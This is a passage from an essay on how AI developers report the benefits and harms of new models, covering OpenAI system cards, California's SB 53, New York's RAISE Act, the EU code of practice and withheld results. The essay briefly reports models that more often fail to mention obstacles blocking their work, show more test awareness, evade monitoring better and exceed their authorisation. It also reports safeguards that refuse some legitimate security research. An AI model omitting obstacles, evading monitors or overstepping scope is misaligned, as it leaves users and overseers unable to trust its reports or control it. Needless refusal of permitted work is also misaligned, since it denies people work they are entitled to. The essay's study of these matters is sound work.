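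GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that uses the model through other software can't assume the same reduction.

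This trade-off benefits users who check every piece of work, because the agent takes fewer improper actions and they will notice if a file is missing. It may leave users who rely on the agent's summary worse off, because an unreported obstacle can make unfinished work look complete.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the highlights at the front of the system card. They include the omitted obstacles, more signs of test awareness, better evasion of monitoring in some tests, and a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, after which OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse. Putting these losses first is good practice, but none of the highlights includes a figure, so readers have to look further into the card to learn how large the losses are. Mowshowitz also argues that similar alignment scores are a bad sign, since tests become more misleading as models improve. That worry seems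 reasonable, but it is a prediction about the tests rather than a result drawn from the scores.

*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) describes the model's benefits far more precisely than the restrictions its safeguards impose. It relays OpenAI's figures that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at under a third of the cost, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. But it says the new cybersecurity safeguards restrict "some" legitimate vulnerability research, so a security team can't tell whether to expect one refusal a month or ten a day.

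OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation. So the company has a standard that can stop a launch. A column for GPT-6.1 Astra next to the one for GPT-6.2 Astra would show readers roughly where that standard lies, which may make the rejected model the most informative option to report.

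OpenAI's stated reasons are less informative. It says it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the GPT-6.2 models, but safeguards can be stronger than earlier ones and still be too weak for the danger. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closer to a standard, describing safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Readers need to know what counts as sufficient before they can judge a release against that standard.

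### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

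The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the reasons for a release more fully. Ziosi and colleagues note that it calls for a safety margin in risk thresholds and for model reports that explain why the developer went ahead. It also calls for a description of how the developer made the decision and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is most of what a release report needs. But the reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the code calls for a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

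None of the three requires developers to show benefits and harms together. A company can comply in full while reporting capability and harm in separate chapters, with results from different configurations. There is also no shared layout that would make the omission obvious. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) warns that the lack of a standard structure for system cards will confuse people trying to compare products.

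There is some evidence that a joint format helps. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short card that lists an AI system's benefits next to its risks and the measures against them. They gave 235 people (AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public) either the card or a full report and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Better emails don't necessarily mean better decisions, and the card described one specific use of AI, which is much easier than describing a general-purpose model. Still, a deployer such as a hospital could adopt a similar card now.

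### Withholding some results

Some results could do harm if a developer published them. A list of the jailbreaks that still work would save an attacker a lot of time, and so would an account of which steps in making a weapon the model explains best. Published test questions may end up in later models' training data, which ruins the test. Companies also have trade secrets to protect.

These are good reasons to withhold prompts, answers and methods, but they rarely apply to rates, which help deployers far more than attackers. Withholding also tends to be one-sided, because nobody has a security reason to hide a good mathematics score, and a table that omits only harms makes the system look better than it is.

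When a developer withholds a result, the report should keep its row, mark it "withheld", and state the reason, who has seen the full result, and whether it was better or worse than the baseline. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but requires them to describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. Occasionally even the direction of a result will be sensitive, for instance if thieves could use it to work out which model is worth stealing. Government evaluators should then see the figure, and the public should at least know that it exists.

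METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, which few outsiders get. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR discloses this at the top of the post, so readers can take it into account, but they can't tell whether the review changed anything. A developer and an evaluator could instead agree beforehand on what the developer may remove, such as details of attacks. The evaluator could then publish the rest and report the number of removals.
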